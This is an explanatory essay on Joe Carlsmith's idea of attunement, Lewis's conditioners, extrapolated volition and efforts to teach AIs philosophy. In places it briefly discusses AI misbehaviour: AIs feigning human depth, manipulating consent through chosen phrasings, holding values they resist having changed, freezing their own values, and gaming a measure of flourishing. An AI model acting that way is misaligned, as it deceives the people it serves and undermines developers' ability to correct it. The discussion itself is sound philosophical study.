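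A realist may be willing to accept reasons that conflict with their own motives, as a comment on Carlsmith's earlier essay *Alienation and meta-ethics* shows. If it turned out that people had most reason to fill the universe with helium, the commenter would conclude that their own motives were broken, since they don't care about helium, and would hope to correct them. The commenter, an active Christian, also expects that if they were sent to hell, they would take comfort in knowing that this was what there was most reason to happen.

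The position is consistent, but if moral facts are so independent of us that they could be about helium, the feeling that a garden is full of meaning is no guide to them unless something connects the two. Facts with no effect on nature would match people's feelings only by luck. A realist could say instead that goodness consists of natural things people can perceive, such as an animal's freedom from pain. Realism would then be close to the perception view and would need the same kind of check. The realist also has to work out which of a person's states is broken, and a cult leader can also call a doubter's motives broken.

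### Wasps, heroin and brainwashing

One reader of *On attunement* noticed that in nearly all the examples, people come to like what they are experiencing. An infant who sees a river for the first time may come to love it, but probably won't start to hate it. Someone replied that a person who walks too close to a wasp nest will notice wasp nests from then on, and each one will remind them that wasps are horrible. This fits part of Carlsmith's description, in which something in the world stands out as new and full of meaning. But nobody would call it attunement, because the word applies only to good changes, just as "contamination" applies only to bad ones. The comment apparently by Byrnes makes a related point. People generally like the idea that their personality will keep developing, but they don't want to become addicted to heroin, be brainwashed or stop caring about their children. Carlsmith's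 essay discusses only the changes that people welcome.

If attunement is defined as a change for the better, it is trivially true that attunement improves people's values. But nobody could then use attunement to find out what matters, because they would have to know which changes were good before they could call any of them attunement.

Carlsmith's description rules out some of these cases because attunement, as he describes it, makes people less concerned with themselves, and a wasp sting or a craving usually doesn't. His examples aren't all pleasant, since the man who goes to look at the pig may come back horrified. But the description doesn't rule out joining a cult, which can also make people forget themselves, open them to others and fill the world with meaning.

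Carlsmith says that knowledge can change his attitude toward green, and this resolves many bad cases. Knowing what heroin does to people over ten years changes how someone sees it, and a convert may leave a cult after learning that its leader faked the miracles. But knowledge doesn't resolve the case of Wentworth's button, which involves no false belief. In the discussion of *Human preferences as RL critic values*, a participant pointed out that their own reward circuitry would rate heroin highly, but that what they have learned over their life keeps them from valuing it. Facts about heroin put people off because of values they already have, and those values may themselves change.

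Carlsmith also says that no part of a person has to be the foundation and each part can criticize the others. For example, an addict's conscience can object to what the drug is doing to the addict's children. This is a safeguard when a change affects only one part of a person, but thorough brainwashing changes the conscience too, so no part is left to object.

His remaining suggestion is that some experiences of caring count as his true heart because he trusts them more and they affect his motives more deeply and for longer. Addiction and trauma also have deep and lasting effects. Trust is a better criterion, since many addicts don't trust their cravings, but it doesn't exclude conversions, which devoted converts do trust. The suggestion may still be right about what a true heart is, but it can't help someone who is unsure which experiences to trust.

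Carlsmith therefore has no criterion for telling good changes from bad ones, and the obvious candidates have problems. One test is whether the person would have approved of the change beforehand. Wentworth in effect applies this test to oxytocin, but it would also have ruled out Smith's coming to love Joni Mitchell, and an agent that applied it strictly might alter itself to prevent its values from ever changing again. Another test is whether the person approves afterward, but a successfully brainwashed person would pass it. A commenter on Wentworth's earlier post noted that many people who try heroin regret it afterward, while almost nobody who has felt companionate love would give up the ability to feel it to avoid a bad relationship. This is useful evidence, but the people who feel love are judging it with values that love has shaped. Wentworth adds that losing the feeling is very different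 from never having had it.

People can reasonably rely on memory without a general rule for when it will mislead them, and Carlsmith could say the same of attunement. But a diary or photograph can show that a memory is wrong, while a person who doubts what they saw in the garden has to rely partly on other experiences of the same kind.

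## What attunement would contribute to a future with powerful AI

A moral realist friend of Carlsmith's worries that the anti-realists who work on AI will remake the world to fit their theory. These anti-realists think that every agent, including themselves, pursues whatever preferences it happens to have. Carlsmith calls such an agent a "Hume-bot". People who believe that no other kind of agent is possible won't try to build another kind, and they may shape later humans on the same model. These AIs and later humans will ask what they want and how to get it without ever asking whether it is worth wanting.

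Carlsmith thinks his friend is too confident in realism, or too willing to bet on it, but he thinks anti-realists can share the worry. Whatever the truth about ethics, people sometimes turn outward with open hearts and try to see more clearly what is good. If this is central to what they care about most, a future without it "has made its heart false", in Carlsmith's words, and would fail by their own standards, much as a future full of paperclips would.

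The argument depends on attunement shaping a person's core values, and Carlsmith doubts that it shapes everyone's. So the argument gives some people a reason to protect attunement, but gives others, such as Wentworth, little reason beyond respect for their neighbors.

A future could lose the experience of attunement, or it could keep the experience but stop letting it guide decisions. For example, a superintelligent AI might maintain a million gardens where people can have Robinson's summer evening, but run everything else on other grounds. Carlsmith also wants the people who hold power to be attuned. That is harder to defend, since he has no test that separates attunement from a persuasive delusion.

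Still, losing attunement could plausibly do damage. In *On the abolition of man*, the seventh essay of the series, Carlsmith points out that people don't make room for a value they can't see. Someone who sees a painting as a strip of canvas won't put it in a museum. A town council can protect a church that none of its members would pray in, but only because other people have told them it matters. If nobody is attuned, the council can still protect what earlier people loved, but it may miss valuable things that nobody has noticed yet.

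### Lewis and the conditioners

Carlsmith's friend borrows the word "conditioners" from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* (1943). Lewis believed that cultures everywhere had recognized one objective moral order, which he called the Tao. He imagined a generation that learns to control human nature completely, in which a few hundred people decide for billions what every later generation will value.

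Parents and teachers have always shaped the young, but Lewis thought they used to be bound by the same morality they taught. A Roman father who believes it is noble to die for one's country passes on what he takes to be true. Another father might not believe it but find it useful that his son does. Lewis compared the sincere father to a bird teaching its young to fly, and the cynical one to a poultry-keeper. The conditioners would be like the cynical father, but with enormous power.

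Carlsmith takes Lewis's warning seriously because people alive today could end up in a position like the one Lewis describes. If AI speeds up technology as much as Yudkowsky expects, one generation may be able to set the values that guide the future, and many people working on the problem hold the anti-realism that Lewis feared. But Carlsmith rejects the conclusion that without the Tao they must be tyrants. He says Lewis mostly frightens his readers with what would follow if there were no Tao, which is not evidence that the Tao exists.

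He also thinks Lewis's idea of tyranny is too broad. Suppose you can create either Alice, who will want only paperclips, or Bob, who will love joy and be glad to exist. Creating Bob doesn't enslave him, because he can think and choose as freely as people whose characters came from genes and luck. Breaking into Alice's house to rewire her brain would be very different. Carlsmith admits that AI training can resemble the break-in, because developers repeatedly adjust a system that already exists, and at some point it may have values that it doesn't want them to change. He thinks anti-realists can still object to changing someone's values in this way. He would welcome a thought experiment meant to change his moral views, but not a direct adjustment of his neurons.

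*On attunement* returns to Lewis with a friendlier reading. Carlsmith suggests taking the Tao less as a moral code that all cultures share and more as "life lived from attunement". He can then accept Lewis's description of it as alive and growing like a tree, and he wants anyone close to a conditioner's power to stay in contact with the Tao. He also likes Lewis's hope for a science that could study a thing as an "It" without losing the "Thou", the philosopher Martin Buber's word for what one meets as a presence and not merely as an object.

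This reading gives up the shared authority that Lewis needed the Tao to have over both rulers and subjects, which let a subject appeal to it against a ruler. But a conditioner's attunement is her own, so if she reports that she has looked at the world with an open heart and learned that people should love obedience, her subjects have no shared code to cite against her. Their protection comes from the ordinary norms that Carlsmith defends elsewhere in the series, such as consent and respect for boundaries. He wants any lasting choice about the future's values to be fair, inclusive and politically legitimate as well as wise.

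### Reasoning and valuing from the inside

Lewis ends his book by warning against "seeing through" everything. A transparent window is useful because the garden behind it is opaque, and a person who could see through the garden too would see nothing. Carlsmith connects this with Lewis's claim that naturalism undermines reason as well as morality. Lewis wrote that if thought is only a by-product of atoms moving in the skull, trusting it is like spilling milk and expecting the splash to make a map of London.

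Carlsmith replies that a causal process can follow rational laws, as the theorem-proving program does. His other example is a machine that adds numbers using marbles. The marbles only roll and fall, but the machine gives the right answers because of how someone arranged its parts. Brains may have such an arrangement too, unlike spilled milk. Scientific evidence for this won't persuade anyone who distrusts reason completely, but no argument could, including Lewis's.

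Carlsmith agrees with Lewis that people have to reason and value from the inside, and he uses this to answer another of Lewis's objections. Lewis thought that once the conditioners could alter the human sense of duty, they couldn't use it to decide whether to alter it, because that sense of duty was itself in question. Carlsmith thinks they could. If someone offered to make them love cruelty, they could refuse because of what they would then do to people they now love. They would be judging by the values they already have, as people do now.

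If people act only on values they can explain, they will leave out much of what they care about, and powerful AI may arrive long before philosophers finish explaining those values. So Carlsmith wants people to use "everything that any part of us knows" about goodness. But while anyone can check the machine's addition by counting the marbles, there is no similar check when two people trust their hearts and disagree. Fanatics can also claim permission to act without a finished theory.

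### Growing toward better values

Yudkowsky once proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. The proposal is meant to avoid imposing today's opinions forever. Carlsmith thinks its language about growing up sounds a lot like Lewis's tree. But he also says that the programmers who set up the procedure would resemble the conditioners, and that one generation's preferences would still be the starting point for everything after it.

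Carlsmith imagines a good future as a civilization that keeps adjusting itself, as a plant gradually grows toward the light, rather than one where conditioners work out the right values and then execute them. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would predict where people's growth would lead, and they could receive the results without having changed much themselves. This looks like a poor substitute for growing if people have to embody their values as well as model them.

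A defender of the proposal can reasonably answer that an accurate prediction would include whatever people were going to learn through attunement. Acting on it early would also spare those who would otherwise suffer while everyone else learned. Slavery lasted for thousands of years while moral views changed slowly. But the AI would need a way to identify the right kinds of growth to extrapolate, since people can also grow up together in a cult. A civilization that corrects itself slowly has the same problem, because it needs a way to tell good changes in its values from bad ones.

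Carlsmith quotes Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, for a more practical case for going slowly. Christiano expects that technology could change the world at a disorienting speed, and thinks people mostly shouldn't let it. In his view, they would want some of its effects, such as less hunger, sickness and conflict, but would also want to keep the incomprehensible at a distance and make some changes carefully. For example, they wouldn't have to make humans much smarter just because they could, or do it quickly.

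Christiano grants that this may not be the best way to live, and that strangely altered minds or perfected virtual worlds might be better. He would wait because people "still have a job to do", which is to decide what should happen in the long run. The moral change we trust most comes from many people thinking and talking, gradually revising their norms and raising new generations. He expects communities that live this way to be the main thread of human history, which eventually determines what fills the universe.

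This argument doesn't depend on attunement, but acting on it would help protect attunement. The woman Robinson describes stays quiet when she sees her daughters' faces so as not to startle the strangeness away. A society that technology remade every few months would leave little room for that kind of quiet attention.

A slow community is also vulnerable. While its members deliberate, a faster group could take control, or competition could change their values without anyone choosing it. Carlsmith doesn't think leaving the future to nature is automatically better than steering it, since nature produced smallpox and parasitic wasps. People who want time to grow will therefore have to control some things firmly, above all any AI that could end that growth.

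### Bears, enemies and plans

*Gentleness and the artificial other* (2024), the first essay in Carlsmith's series, begins with Timothy Treadwell as an example of someone who was too gentle. Treadwell, an environmental activist, spent thirteen summers living among grizzly bears in Alaska. He petted the bears, talked to them and said he would die for them. He refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. One of the men who cleaned up the site said Treadwell had acted as if he were with "people wearing bear costumes".

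Werner Herzog, who made the documentary *Grizzly Man* about Treadwell, saw no kinship or mercy in the faces of the bears Treadwell filmed, only a half-bored interest in food. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, and that Herzog sees them as too blank. But the bears didn't have to return Treadwell's feelings. Carlsmith compares Treadwell to a woman he knew who loved a man so strongly that it took her a long time to notice he didn't love her back.

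Anyone who hopes to approach AI through attunement faces a serious problem because, Carlsmith says, AIs will appear in human guise. Developers train them to seem human, and the AIs may have reasons of their own to seem more so. Unlike a bear, a superintelligent AI would know very well what moves the person watching it, and it could produce the feeling of a deep encounter whether or not there was anything behind it. Openness to such a system is valuable only alongside other evidence about what it is and what it will do.

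In the final essay of the series, *Loving a world you don't trust* (2024), Carlsmith returns to Treadwell and worries that his praise of receptivity has made things sound too soft. He praises seriousness, strength, growth and technology, and says that some bad things are simply bad. He thinks people should try to understand what they are facing, but that sometimes it is right to fight or kill it, as with cancer cells or invading Nazi soldiers. While writing the series, he was reminded of how much pain there is in the world, and he no longer liked something he had written about yin.

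Carlsmith reconciles this with attunement by separating trust from love. You can carry bear spray without thinking the bear's eyes are dead, and you can love your five-year-old son without letting him handle your finances. Carlsmith largely shares the deep atheist's mistrust of nature and intelligence, but he also feels reverence toward the world, and he says he meant *On attunement* in particular to point at that difference. A deep atheist who accepts that essay does not disagree with him on this. He also thinks deep atheists sometimes talk as if they stood outside the universe and judged it. People are part of the universe, so how good it turns out to be depends partly on what they do.

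The distinction between love and trust answers the charge that attunement makes people naive, but it doesn't provide a way to keep a superintelligence under control. A commenter on Carlsmith's introduction to the series admires the essays and tends to agree with their direct arguments, but rejects a message that others have taken from them, that niceness and respect for boundaries could be the basis of a concrete response to the danger. The commenter would like this to be true but writes that "no such viable plan exists".

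Carlsmith never offered such a plan, and he warns in the same introduction that everyone may die if certain technical problems aren't solved. The objection still applies to anyone who expects attunement to make AI safe. When Carlsmith pictures a civilization growing toward the light, he assumes that people have already survived the arrival of superintelligence and kept some say over what happens next.

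### Teaching AIs to do philosophy

Carlsmith came closer to the technical problem in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), written after he joined Anthropic, though he speaks only for himself in it. AIs will face situations unlike any in their training and will have to decide how human concepts apply there. His main example is manipulation. Suppose an AI wants to ask a woman whether a certain way of influencing her is acceptable, and it can foresee that she will say yes to one phrasing of the question and no to another. Asking her doesn't leave the decision to her, because the AI's choice of words will settle the answer. The AI has to extend the concept of manipulation in a way that people would endorse on reflection.

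Carlsmith distinguishes the ability to do "human-like" philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the ability, since a superintelligence would know how humans extend their concepts. He worries more about whether it would reason that way when deciding what to do. He calls the philosophy "human-like" because there may be no answer in ethics that all rational beings would reach. Teaching it may therefore be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching mathematics.

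Carlsmith doesn't think AIs need perfect philosophy to be safe, because it takes no subtlety to see that killing everyone is wrong. Developers could first build AIs that reliably avoid such things, then use their help with harder questions. Manipulation is an awkward exception, since these AIs would already be able to manipulate people. Among other research, he suggests letting AIs reflect on their own ethical views in a contained setting and studying where they end up. Researchers would still have to judge whether the AIs' views had improved.

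Although the essay doesn't mention attunement, it shares the earlier essay's view that people needn't settle the whole future in advance. Carlsmith says they need to take the next few steps well. But an AI could meet his standard through careful argument, without anything like receptivity.

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful about finding correct answers. *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest post for Forethought, puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. One proposal is for philosophers to grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning until the AIs surpass the philosophers. Those AIs would then grade the next generation. This could work because people can often recognize better philosophy than they can write. Another proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to train several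 superintelligences to reason in different ways, see which one does best on questions with checkable answers, and then trust that one on philosophy.

Bentham's Bulldog admits that either plan could fail. The ladder might produce AIs that reason equally well and never agree, as an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might. Shulman's plan might not work if good ethics depends on starting with the right intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog also raises a worry close to Carlsmith's, though the post never mentions him or attunement. An AI that can't feel pleasure or pain might be unable to see why pleasure is desirable and pain isn't. He replies that AIs trained on human writing will probably pick up human intuitions, and that people could build conscious AIs for moral reflection if they had to. Picking up human intuitions would preserve much of what people have already noticed, but it is less clear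 that it would help an AI notice something new.

Forethought is also funding an AI philosophy competition with $11,000 in prizes, organized by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley. The judges include the philosophers David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organizers expect to announce results at the end of January. Entrants had to explain how they produced each essay. The competition may show how well AIs can do philosophy when someone sets them up for it, but it is little evidence of how an AI will reason when it has something at stake.

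A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong uses "attunement" in a different sense, without reference to Carlsmith. Its author means the slow training of intuition through exposure and consequences, as when a chess player learns to sense a bad move. On this view, moral intuitions are about what makes societies last and flourish. AlphaZero learned chess without studying human games, and the author suggests training AIs similarly in many simulated societies, where the goal would be flourishing instead of winning. This idea is closer to the learning account of the brain than to Robinson's garden, since it depends on feedback and doesn't require anyone to find the world full of meaning.

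The proposal has an advantage over Carlsmith's idea because it specifies what good intuitions should track. The author's best guess is that a society flourishes to the extent that it supports real diversity without becoming uniform. But the author grants that flourishing takes time to become apparent, that it shifts as the members' values change, and that an AI could learn to game any fixed measure of it. Lessons from artificial societies also might not apply to human ones. And the author's own example of resilient diversity, a rainforest, contains a lot of suffering, since many animals there starve or are eaten alive.
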